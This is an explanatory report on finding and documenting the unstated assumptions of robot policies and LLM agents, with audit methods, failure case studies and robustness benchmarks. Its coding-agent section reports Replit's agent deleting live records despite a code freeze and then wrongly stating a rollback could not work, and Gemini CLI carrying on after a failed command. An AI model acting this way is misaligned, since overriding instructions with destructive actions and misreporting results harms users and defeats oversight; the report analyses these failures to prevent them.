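# Finding and documenting the unstated assumptions of trained robot policies and AI agents

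## What an unstated assumption is and why training hides it

An unstated assumption of a robot or software agent is a fact about its surroundings that must be true for the system to succeed, but that isn't in any document available to the people who deploy or use it. The designers of a conventional machine choose most of the conditions it needs and can list them, but a system that learns from examples gets its conditions from those examples, and its developers may discover one only when the system fails.

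A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps a robot's or agent's observations to its next action. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through tools such as file commands, searches or database writes. Both kinds of system depend on environmental assumptions, which are facts about the surroundings, hardware, tools or users that must hold for them to succeed. A precondition is an assumption that must be true just before a particular action or skill starts.

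### Contact, tools and users

Before a robot arm moves a bottle to a basket, the bottle must be in its gripper. Roboticists often write such a precondition as a predicate, a statement that is true or false of any given state. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, give the example Grasped(mug, hand). In the formalism they review, a skill consists of an initiation set (the states from which the robot may start the skill), a rule for when to stop, and a policy. The precondition describes the initiation set. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that maps images directly to movements supplies the policy but does not specify the initiation set.

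An LLM agent can pay an invoice only if a payment service exists. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* that benchmarks for such agents largely assume that the tools a task needs are available. They removed from each task the tools that every successful run had used, and told nine models to first judge whether the task was feasible and to stop if a required tool was missing. The models wrongly went ahead in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model. Human checkers confirmed that over 94% of a sample of the altered tasks were impossible, so mislabelled tasks can explain only a small part of these errors.

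The third example concerns the user's role. A shop's agent that changes a delivery address on request assumes that the person asking is allowed to change it for that account. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a retail benchmark. When the lookup returned the second customer first, agents modified the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Those were somewhat older models, but the benchmark had contained the assumption all along, and it did no harm while no two customers happened to share a name and zip code.

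### Success probability and reliance

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a robustness test for VLAs, describes an environment by its visual setting, its objects and their starting layout. A policy's score is the probability that it reaches a state satisfying the instruction within a fixed number of steps. We write this probability as p(policy, environment) for a given task, and we extend "environment" to include hardware, tools and users so that the notation also covers LLM agents.

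Next choose a threshold τ, say 0.95. The environments in which the policy is good enough form the set

E(policy, τ) = { environment : p(policy, environment) ≥ τ }.

The threshold is a decision about acceptable risk, and a stricter one shrinks the set. Environmental assumptions mark the set's edges. To measure how much a policy depends on one condition c, compare two environments that differ in c alone:

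reliance on c = p(policy, environment) − p(policy, environment with only c removed).

If an arm succeeds in 96 of 100 attempts with a dry bottle and in 30 of 100 with a wet one, its reliance on dryness is about 0.66, provided nothing else changed. If the light was also dimmer for the wet bottle, the drop would combine the effects of both changes. Reliance also varies with the starting environment, since water may make a heavy bottle slip but not a light one. Removing some conditions makes the task impossible for any policy. With no bottle on the table, the probability of success, p, is zero whatever the arm does, but policies can still be compared by whether they stop or carry on.

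Under these definitions, a policy can rely on an assumption without representing it inside the network. A wedge under a door relies on friction with the floor but contains no description of friction. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, a bottle of salad dressing, from the scene, the model still made its grasping motion towards the usual spot. They call this "grasping the air". A policy can rely entirely on the bottle's presence without any internal signal that stands for it, so a developer who searches a network for its assumptions may find none, however strong the reliance.

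### A toy gripper

Suppose a developer records 100 demonstrations. In each, a person steers the arm to the bottle, closes the gripper, lifts the bottle five steps later, and carries it to the basket. The recordings include camera images, the arm's pose, and readings from a force sensor in the wrist. In all 100, the gripper has hold of the bottle after it closes.

Training could return a timing policy, which lifts five steps after the gripper closes, whatever the force sensor shows. It could also return a contact policy, which lifts after five steps if the sensor shows a load and otherwise opens the gripper and tries again. Training by imitation penalises a policy for each recorded step at which its action differs from the person's. The sensor showed a load at every recorded lift, so the two policies choose the same actions throughout the data and incur the same penalty. Holding back 20 demonstrations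 as a test does not tell them apart, because every grasp in those demonstrations succeeds too.

Now suppose that one closure in ten misses, that the contact policy retries at most once, that a retry also works nine times in ten, and that everything after a good grasp succeeds. Then p is 0.9 for the timing policy and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 for the contact policy. A policy's reliance on the first closure holding is the drop in its success rate between runs in which that closure holds and runs in which it misses. The drop is 1 for the timing policy (from 1 to 0) and 0.1 for the contact policy (from 1 to 0.9). No score computed on the demonstrations could have shown this difference.

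No recording shows a closed, empty gripper, so a policy that reads the force sensor and swings the arm backwards after a miss also fits the data perfectly. Nothing in the demonstrations trains a policy to check for contact or shows what to do when contact is missing.

Real VLAs show the same behaviour. In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe policies that continue to the basket after a failed grasp, and they suggest both gaps as causes. In successful demonstrations, the arm's pose correlates with progress through the task, so a pose that resembles the carrying stage may trigger carrying movements even when the gripper is empty. Demonstrations of uninterrupted success also contain almost no retries. Their remedy trains separate policies for grasping, carrying and retrying, and switches between them based on force readings and the grasp command. On a simulated suction-gripper benchmark,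 it raised the success rate from 69.2% to 87.6% for one VLA and from 85.9% to 92.4% for another. These results fit their explanation, but the remedy changes several things at once, so the gains don't establish how much of the problem came from reliance on pose.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) give a clearer demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned a VLA called π0 on two batches of real robot data. One batch paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When the robot was given instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out C. The viewpoint had predicted the right action throughout training, so the policy had learned to rely on it and ignore the instruction.

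Xing and colleagues also work out how strong such a coincidence is. Take two batches that share no viewpoints and no object positions, and suppose that within each batch the two vary independently. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and position, a measure that runs from 0 (one tells nothing about the other) to 1 (one determines the other), is then

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety, measured as entropy in bits, of viewpoints and positions within the two batches. With a single viewpoint and a single position per batch, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common positions in each, every entropy is 3 bits, C is 12, and the measure falls to 0.25. Overlap between the batches weakens the link further. Robot datasets do poorly on both counts, because each laboratory films a few scenes from a few angles and different laboratories'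 scenes hardly overlap.

Tests could expose these unstated assumptions if they varied what training held constant, but often they don't. Zhou and colleagues found that in LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for VLAs, a test task differs from its training task only in the starting positions, by amounts too small to see. The instruction, visual setting, objects and success criterion stay the same. A success rate above 90% on such a test is therefore evidence about only one small neighbourhood of E(policy, τ).

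### Underspecification

This problem is an instance of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they define a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If the pipeline selects predictors only by that score, its choice among them is arbitrary. It can depend on the random seed, a number that sets both the network's starting weights and the order of the data.

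D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar kind of failure, in which the training data reward the wrong feature. One earlier system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Ignoring the ink would have lowered its accuracy on the training data, so any well-trained copy should share the defect. When a pipeline is underspecified, a sound predictor scores only as well as the others, so the pipeline has no basis for choosing it. Copies trained in the same way should then differ in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences when they changed only details such as the seed in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

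The toy gripper is underspecified in this sense, since the contact policy does no worse on the demonstrations. D'Amour and colleagues studied predictors, not robots, but imitation learning also trains a model to predict recorded answers, so their argument should apply to it too. A retrained copy of a policy may therefore rely on different conditions from the original, even if its test score is the same. Adding another thousand demonstrations in which every closure holds would not help.

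### Why no list of preconditions is complete

It is impossible to list every precondition of a task, and so to train or test for each one. *Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper on common-sense reasoning in logic, calls this the qualification problem. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and however long the list grows, someone can think of another requirement. McCarthy imagines a listener who hears the solution to a river-crossing puzzle and objects that the boat may leak. When that is ruled out, the listener suggests that a sea monster may swallow the boat.

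McCarthy's answer is a rule of conjecture. We state that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, then suppose that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. With this kind of reasoning, adding a fact can mean that a conclusion no longer follows, which never happens in ordinary deduction. For example, once we add the fact that the boat has a leak, we can no longer conclude that it can cross, so the reliability of the conjecture depends on which facts we considered.

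Assigning probabilities does not remove the difficulty. McCarthy notes that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of a bridge or a sea monster, so they never assign those possibilities a probability. The same limit applies to the set E(policy, τ), because a developer can estimate p only for environments that somebody has thought to describe. An incomplete list of preconditions is still useful. A rule for rowboats that omits sea monsters works on most rivers, and the practical problem is choosing which conditions to include.

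### What a specification leaves to the world

Software engineers met the same problem from another side. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a framework for it in a 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives its central formula as

E, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification, which fixes the machine's behaviour at its sensors and switches. E is a set of statements about the environment that are true whatever the machine does, which many engineers call domain assumptions. It is different from the set of environments above. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from E and S together; S alone is not enough to prove it.

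Jackson's example is a lift. The requirement is that the car stop at the floor, and the specification is that the machine switch the motor off when the floor sensor comes on. Two of the environment facts are that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car coasts another 8 inches once the motor is off. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch short, which is fine. If wear lengthened the coasting distance to 14 inches, the car would stop nearly six inches too high, even though the software still met its specification.

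In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes facts about the environment that rest on natural law from hypotheses that may stop being true. One example is a car that releases its handbrake when the motor speeds up. Its designers assume that the motor speeds up only when the driver wants to leave. But air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver wants to stay put. A similar error, assuming that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving along the runway, may have led to a landing accident at Warsaw.

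With conventional software, an engineer can find the domain assumptions by attempting the proof and noting what it needs. This method doesn't work for learned systems. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) observe in *A reference model for requirements engineering* that the S of a learned system is informal too. Nobody wrote down that the timing policy lifts after five steps, so nobody can derive from it that the closure must hold. Developers have to estimate such conditions from behaviour, by measuring p in one environment after another.

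### False, unchecked and uncheckable

An assumption is false when the condition does not hold in the current environment. It is unchecked when the available sensors or tools could show whether the condition holds, but the system does not use them to check. It is uncheckable when every available sensor reading and tool result would be the same whether or not the condition held. Whether an assumption is false depends on the environment, while the other two terms describe the system's access to that environment, so an unchecked or uncheckable assumption can be either true or false. The timing policy's assumption of contact was unchecked throughout, but it was true for 100 demonstrations and became false at the first missed closure.

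Zhao and colleagues define access precisely for LLM agents. They treat an agent's evidence as the set of world states that could have produced what it has seen. A claim is settled if it is true in all of those states, refuted if it is true in none, and open otherwise. Suppose an agent searches for a passenger's name. If the tool returns one reservation but reports a total of two, the claim that only one reservation fits is refuted. If the tool returns only the first match, without a total, the claim stays open even when there is just one. If no permitted lookup can show whether there are more, the agent can only ask.

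A developer can write a check for an unchecked assumption, but better programming doesn't help with an uncheckable one. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot identify who pressed which button, so the customer needs new equipment or a different requirement. Sometimes a robot can test an assumption by acting instead of using a dedicated sensor. Kroemer and colleagues note that a robot can pull on a door to verify that it is locked. Similarly, a gripper without a force sensor could lift a centimetre and look at the table to check whether it has picked up the bottle. Such tests require acting briefly on a doubtful assumption, which is harmless when lifting a bottle but unacceptable when the action is an irreversible deletion.

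Checks also rest on assumptions. When a machine cannot monitor a condition directly, van Lamsweerde's method substitutes a condition the machine can monitor and adds a statement that the two agree. For the gripper, the statement is that the force reading exceeds a threshold exactly when the gripper holds the bottle. Peng and colleagues set that threshold by hand for each dataset, high enough that the sensor's fluctuations under no load stay below it. A very light object might never reach the threshold, so the arm would keep retrying a grasp that had worked. The arm might also set off without the bottle if the empty gripper pressed against the rim of the basket and pushed the reading over the threshold.

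## Assumption audits and the lessons of past failures

An assumption audit is a structured review that lists what a system relies on, with evidence and an owner for each item. Developers can do one before running any tests, using documents, code, training data and interviews. The four failures below involve a spacecraft, a fleet of driverless cars and two coding agents. Investigators, companies or users established most of the facts. The audit questions were inferred in hindsight, and nobody knows whether a reviewer would have asked them at the time.

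### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during the descent, so a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had to reason from designs and ground tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down 40 metres above the ground. The board had "little doubt" about this, though it judged six other kinds of failure plausible too.

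Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that switched on when the foot met the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over. The software therefore read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two "on" readings in a row as a landing. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and in tests the jolt typically switched a sensor on for 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would cover two readings, and the software would then store a touchdown and never clear it. At 40 metres, when the radar enabled the engine cutoff, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The jolt had ended by then, so the sensor would pass the check, and the stored touchdown would shut the engines down. The lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended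 2.4.

The software relied on the assumption that only contact with the ground could produce two "on" readings. The system's engineers had tried to guard against false signals by requiring the software not to use the sensors until the lander was within 12 metres of the surface, which they later changed to 40. JPL found that this rule did not mention false signals and never reached the software specification. The programmers did not know about the signals, and nobody tested for them.

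Other people on the project knew about the false signal, or could have. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had produced it. Two weeks later, the programmers went through the touchdown code line by line with colleagues, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running. This might have exposed the fault, but an error in a wiring drawing kept the sensor signals from getting through. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the feet to confirm that the sensors worked, but they never repeated the unfolding test. An auditor could have asked what besides the ground can switch the sensor on, and whether the software stores that signal.

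Yet experts had identified this possible failure before the landing. After losing the lander's sister craft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to draw up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could go wrong. It included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, the contractor, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts accepted this description as evidence and had no further concerns.

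### Waymo's closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the first cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into scheduled construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

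These causes imply two assumptions, though Waymo did not describe them in those terms. One is that a car will recognise a closure from the signs and cones at the scene. The other is that steering away from another hazard will never lead the car into a closed lane. The road crews who planned the Phoenix closures knew about them in advance, and Waymo probably could have too, since its remedy included operational changes to identify planned zones. A reviewer might have asked how a car learns that a lane is closed, and what it does when staying out of that lane conflicts with avoiding another hazard.

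Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and the company then stopped freeway rides in every market. It also issued a new recall, whose interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The autumn incidents may have had different causes from those in the spring, but the first of them was still reason to re-examine whether the cars could recognise closures.

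### Two coding agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and erased live records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,100 companies. It then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

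Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. This remedy suggests that the setup had relied on one of two assumptions, either that development commands would never touch live records or that a written instruction would be enough to stop the agent. The second assumption failed within days, when the agent deleted data despite a code freeze. Replit's engineers knew how the platform connected agents to databases, so they were the people to ask which destructive commands an agent's credentials allowed, and what would block those commands if the agent ignored its instructions.

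The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's agent for running commands on a user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. In the reconstruction Gupta later published, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved the files to a destination that did not exist. Gupta could not find the files again. Windows can treat such a move as a change of name, so each file may have overwritten the one before, though this is an inference from the commands.

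The agent did not check its assumption that the folder existed, though a directory listing would have settled it. Commands can fail, so a useful audit question is what the agent looks at after each command to confirm that it worked.

### Building the list

An audit starts by listing each component's inputs and outputs, including those passed between components. Next to each input, reviewers write how the component interprets it and what else could produce the same value. After the lander's loss, JPL similarly asked engineers to identify every hardware input to the software's decisions, document how it behaves and test the logic with spurious signals. It also wanted the engineers responsible for a piece of equipment to attend reviews of the software that uses it.

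The same exercise works for an LLM agent. An empty search result can mean that no record exists, the search failed, or the agent lacks permission to see the record. The agent's possible outputs include every command its credentials allow, even those its designers think it is unlikely to use.

Reviewers then search the training data for variables that never change. They can do this for logged variables by counting distinct values. They should also look for variables that change only together, such as the camera viewpoint and the instruction in the experiment by Xing and colleagues. Nobody logs everything, so reviewers also need to watch some of the recordings and ask the people who made them about details such as the table's height and how often they wiped it.

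A little arithmetic shows how much an unbroken record is worth. If a condition fails independently with probability f in each demonstration, the chance that it holds in all n of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A condition that held in all 100 demonstrations could therefore still fail in up to about 3% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound applies only if the demonstrations resemble operation, and there are sometimes signs in the record that they don't. The gripper in the earlier example misses one closure in ten when it works alone. At that rate, 100 successful closures in a row would happen about three times in 100,000. Either the person steering grasped more reliably than the policy does or somebody deleted the failed attempts, and the audit should include whichever explanation applies.

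A feature that stays constant across the data is only a candidate assumption. Every demonstration may show a white table even if the policy doesn't use the table's colour, so controlled tests are needed to find out whether it does.

For each candidate assumption, reviewers ask what the system would do if the condition failed, and whether any sensor reading or tool result would be different. Ordinary code often leaves the answer unclear. Harel, Aßmann and colleagues describe "silent conditions", which a program checks in some places but not in others, in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*. Where the check is missing, a reviewer can't tell whether the programmer thought the condition was always true, always false or irrelevant, or forgot it. A neural network usually contains no explicit checks to read, so reviewers will often have to record "unknown"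 until somebody runs a test.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, gives reviewers prompts for this step. They draw the controllers in a system, the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they consider what happens if the controller omits it, gives it when it would do harm, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for too long or too short a time. Then they look for feedback that could lead to each mistake. For example, a false record of touchdown could make the lander cut off its engines too early. Reviewers would then need someone who knows the sensor to explain what could create such a record.

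### Evidence, owners and voiding events

The last step is to turn the list into a register. Each entry needs evidence that the condition holds, a person responsible for it and an event that would void it. The illustrative entries below are for the bottle-moving arm, a shop's customer-service agent and a coding agent.

| Assumption | If it fails | Evidence to collect | Owner | Voided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
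| The gripper holds the bottle after closing | The arm carries nothing to the basket | Grasp attempts by the policy itself, including misses | Grasping engineer | New gripper pads or a new type of bottle |
| A high force reading means a held bottle | The arm leaves empty-handed | Readings with the empty gripper pressed against the basket | Sensor engineer | Sensor replacement or recalibration |
| Name and zip code identify one customer | The agent edits the wrong account | A search for duplicates in the live records | Database manager | The first duplicate |
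| Development commands cannot reach live data | The agent can erase live records | An attempted write to a dummy live record, using the agent's credentials | Platform engineer | Any change to credentials or connections |

The evidence column would have mattered most for the lander. The fault-tree experts could have asked for a test of the claim "The software ignores early touchdown signals" in which a sensor came on only briefly. The project had run a similar test with a sensor that stayed on. The software passed, which gave the engineers some confidence in it, but of the two cases, it handled only that one correctly.

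A voiding event has to be something a particular person will notice. "When someone replaces the force sensor" works if the person replacing it knows about the register, but "if conditions change" is useless because nobody is notified when conditions change. Developers can publish parts of the register in model cards. Assumption-alignment tracking, a method for monitoring robots, also starts from a list of assumptions.

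### Comparing a system with outside knowledge

The steps so far depend heavily on who takes part. Harel and colleagues set out to make part of the work more methodical, and eventually automatic. They define a hidden assumption as something that would belong in a requirements document but that the people it affects don't pursue because they are unaware of it.

They distinguish these assumptions partly by who is unaware of them. Some are undocumented but familiar to everyone involved. Some are in code or documents that the affected people never see. Others are hidden from developers, customers and users. The lander's false signal comes closest to the second case, since one group had measured it and another group needed to know about it. A meeting between the groups can fix that kind of problem, but an assumption that nobody on the project knows about has to be found another way.

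The classification also covers where assumptions originate. Some come from the application, as when designers of a city driving system normally suppose that road users do not fly. Others come from how a specification divides up the world. Sorting everything into road users and stationary obstacles implies that nothing is both, although a house on the back of a truck is. A specification may also treat a change as instantaneous when it has intermediate stages, such as a half-closed gripper. The specification language can introduce assumptions too, because two rules triggered by the same event may leave their order unspecified. In code, a constant involves a choice of value and, less visibly, a belief that one value suits every case. The toy gripper's five-step delay before lifting involves both.

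Many of these classes apply to the code, prompts and tool definitions around a learned policy, but are less useful for the policy itself, because it has no named states or written rules for a reviewer to question.

Harel and colleagues propose finding assumptions by comparing two collections of material. The first is everything about the system, including requirements, code, test cases, manuals with their small print, sales brochures and error reports. The second is what people already know about such systems from textbooks, standards, competing products and accounts of famous failures. Reviewers map one collection onto the other and examine the gaps in both directions. For example, if every guide to online shops covers taxes that depend on location but the shop's code never uses location, the developers may be assuming that all customers live in one place.

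Harel and colleagues also suggest generating questions from the structure of a specification. For every pair of named states, a tool could generate the question of whether the system might be in both at once. A specification with 200 states has 19,900 pairs, and they accept that large systems would need sampling or some way to pick suspicious cases. Old complaints are another source of questions, including tickets that support staff closed because everything "worked as expected", since the user evidently expected something else.

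They tested separate parts of this process with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. The model expanded abbreviated variable names such as "SlsTx" into "Sales Tax", recognised a short calculation as a price with a discount and tax, and listed what an online shop has to handle. When given two distinctions about a vehicle's state (moving or standing, engine on or off), it proposed ten more, including load, tyre condition and driver alertness.

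In the most relevant trial, Harel and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the equations of a pendulum and then for the assumptions behind them. It listed 13, including a small angle, no friction and a rigid rod, but left out that the pivot stays fixed and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. When asked about those two points directly, it answered correctly. The researchers concluded that a tool should always ask which points are fixed in space and how many dimensions the problem has.

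Harel and colleagues call these demonstrations rudimentary. They did not count how many suggestions were useless, compare the model with human reviewers, or run the whole process on a real system. Still, the pendulum result suggests that a general question can bring out something that an open request misses. Current models may well produce a fuller list, but one trial provides no success rate to compare them with.

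### Keeping the register current

A register describes a system as it was when reviewers finished the register. In *Accountable partial understanding* (October 2026), Dykstra considers what happens afterwards, particularly when AI agents write code, change security settings or summarise evidence faster than people can review the work. The paper proposes assumption tracking, in which developers attach each assumption to the claims and evidence that depend on it. They would note with each test result which behaviour the test did and did not exercise, and record with each agent action the conditions under which the agent had authority to act. Dykstra wants to make the critical assumptions visible, not to capture every background belief.

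Two proposed measures would show whether the tracking works. Evidence linkage measures whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence that people can inspect, explicit assumptions and a responsible person. If an auditor can trace seven of an action's ten claims to all three, the linkage could be scored at 0.7, though Dykstra gives no formula. Invalidation latency is the time a system takes to detect that something it relied on no longer applies. Suppose a shop first has two customers with the same name and zip code on Monday, and the agent's operators find out on Thursday. At 200 address changes a day, the agent will have made 600 changes based on an entry that was no longer valid.

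Auditors could measure this latency by making deliberate changes. Dykstra suggests updating a dependency, altering a prompt or a tool's permissions, or cutting off some monitoring data. The auditors would then check whether the system identifies the affected claims and narrows the agent's authority where necessary. An earlier case is the lander's leg test of June 1998, which was no longer evidence about the touchdown software once technicians had found the wiring error. Nobody marked the test as void or reran it in the 18 months before the landing.

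Dykstra calls the approach a framework rather than a completed method. The paper reports no measurements, and Dykstra acknowledges that the mechanisms for detecting invalid assumptions remain largely unspecified. Another candidate measure is the fraction of critical assumptions that developers have recorded, but to calculate it, someone has to know about the unrecorded ones.

Safety engineers already record assumptions in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A common notation for these arguments has a separate symbol for assumptions, which are statements accepted as true without support. The symbol helps readers see what a conclusion depends on, but it doesn't establish that the assumption is true. Dykstra regards safety cases as the closest precedent for assumption tracking. Safety cases traditionally depend on the system and its evidence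 staying fairly stable and on people managing the changes, and an agent that edits its own code and tests undermines both conditions.

### What reviewers fail to imagine

One objection to assumption audits is that reviewers can list only what they can think of, and McCarthy's rowboat shows why they will never think of everything. The four failures are weaker evidence for this objection than they may seem. The lander's experts had thought of an early shutdown. Lane closures, failed commands and development tools with access to live data are familiar problems to people who work in those fields. The failures happened more often because nobody demanded a test, or because the person with the relevant knowledge was elsewhere.

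Four well-explained incidents are a biased sample, though. A failure that nobody could have imagined beforehand may also go unexplained afterwards, and so never appear in a collection like this. The lander's fault also supports the objection, because it was found by accident after code reviews, unit tests and a team of more than 50 experts had missed it. During a test of the next lander, an engineer pressed the button that simulates touchdown too early and released it on noticing the mistake. The engines then unexpectedly shut down too soon.

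Some parts of an audit need little imagination. A search for constants will find any logged variable that never changes, even one no reviewer would have thought to mention. Questions about pairs of states cover combinations that a person would skip, but only for states somebody has named. Unplanned or random inputs can go beyond the logged variables and named states, so an audit is a poor substitute for testing.

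Long lists of assumptions also have drawbacks. Harel and colleagues point out that hidden assumptions often keep a design simple and cheap, and that examining one takes time. A low-cost gadget not designed for harsh conditions may need only a line about this in its manual. Reviewers who treat every assumption as equally urgent will probably spend too little time on those that involve irreversible actions.

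### Asking a model for its own assumptions

Developers can ask an LLM agent to list its own assumptions, and it will produce a list in seconds. This is a reasonable way to get suggestions, because the list only has to contain a few items that the reviewers would have missed, and a wrong item takes them a minute to read. The list is much less useful as evidence that it is complete or that the conditions on it hold.

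The pendulum trial shows that a model can omit assumptions that it recognises when asked about them. A model can also be wrong about its surroundings, as the Replit agent was about the rollback. After the deletion, that agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, but nobody has shown that this describes what caused the deletion. The missing-tool tests by Cheng and colleagues showed that even directly asking a model to check one kind of assumption is unreliable.

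A policy can't report a condition that it relies on but doesn't represent, such as the wedge under the door. A robot policy that outputs only movements can't list any of its assumptions. Developers could give its documentation to a language model, but that model would be inferring the policy's assumptions from the same papers as any other outsider.

Dykstra distinguishes an AI system that produces material for others to inspect from one that certifies its own work. An agent that writes a patch, writes the tests and then declares the tests sufficient has provided no independent evidence. Asking another model to check the work helps less than it seems to if both models have the same prompts, tools and data. In a sensible arrangement, a model drafts entries for the register, the owners collect the evidence, and the agent cannot edit the tests or the register.

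### How well audits work

There is very little controlled evidence on whether assumption audits reduce later failures, and no controlled trial appears to have tested this for robot policies or LLM agents. The trials by Harel and colleagues had no comparison group, and Dykstra's measures have not yet been applied. Accident reports show that a question would have been worth asking, but they can't show how often reviewers ask it in time, or how many other questions would have revealed nothing useful.

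Such a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could build systems with known dependencies, assign teams at random to an audit or to an ordinary review of the same length, and count how many dependencies each team finds and how many false leads it follows. Later failures in operation would be a better outcome to measure, but serious ones are rare, so a study would need to follow many systems or run for a long time.

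In the meantime, a developer can get a rough idea of what an audit has missed by running it twice. Software inspectors have borrowed a method for this from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If two teams work separately and find a and b assumptions, with m in common, the estimated total is

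a × b / m.

Suppose one team finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The formula is accurate only if the teams work independently and every assumption is equally easy to find, and neither condition is likely to hold. Two teams of robot engineers will notice the same loose cable and overlook whatever their training has taught them to take for granted, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Recruiting the second team from another trade, such as the warehouse staff who work beside the robot, would make the estimate more believable and probably lengthen the list.

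## Changing one condition at a time to see what a robot policy relies on

An assumption audit ends with a list of conditions the policy may rely on, such as the white table that appears in every demonstration. To find out whether the policy depends on the table's colour, a developer can freeze the policy's weights and measure how far its success rate falls when only that colour changes. Engineers call this perturbation testing. It measures only the policy's behaviour, so it works on networks that nobody can interpret.

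The result to expect from a sound policy depends on whether the change affects the correct action. The policy should still succeed with a new tablecloth, but it should do something else when the instruction names a different object. Developers who test only changes that leave the correct action the same can mistake a policy that ignores an input for one that copes well with variation in it.

### Seven kinds of change

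The standard tests in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark described earlier, hardly differ from its training scenes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven conditions across its 40 tasks. Some changes were large, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance. They generated 14,000 variants, discarded those that all or most of their trial models solved, and kept 10,030. Each policy gets one attempt at each variant.

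The table gives success rates in per cent for OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024 that uses one fixed camera, and for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Condition changed | Variants | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | – | 76.5 | 97.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 23.0 | 79.5 |
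| Lighting | 1,142 | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background textures | 1,076 | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All seven | 10,030 | 15.6 | 69.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls 65 points when the arm starts in a different pose and 4 points when the background changes. These drops somewhat overestimate how much the policy relies on each condition, because the benchmark leaves out the easiest variants. Before that filtering, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 37.2% of the changed starting poses.

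Policies that score well on a standard benchmark can differ greatly in what they rely on. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera, and it still scored 95.3% on standard LIBERO, but only 10.4% when they moved the fixed camera. Three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when the researchers blacked out the fixed camera's image. The wrist view also helps to explain why lighting affects these models so little, since a close-up changes less when the light source moves.

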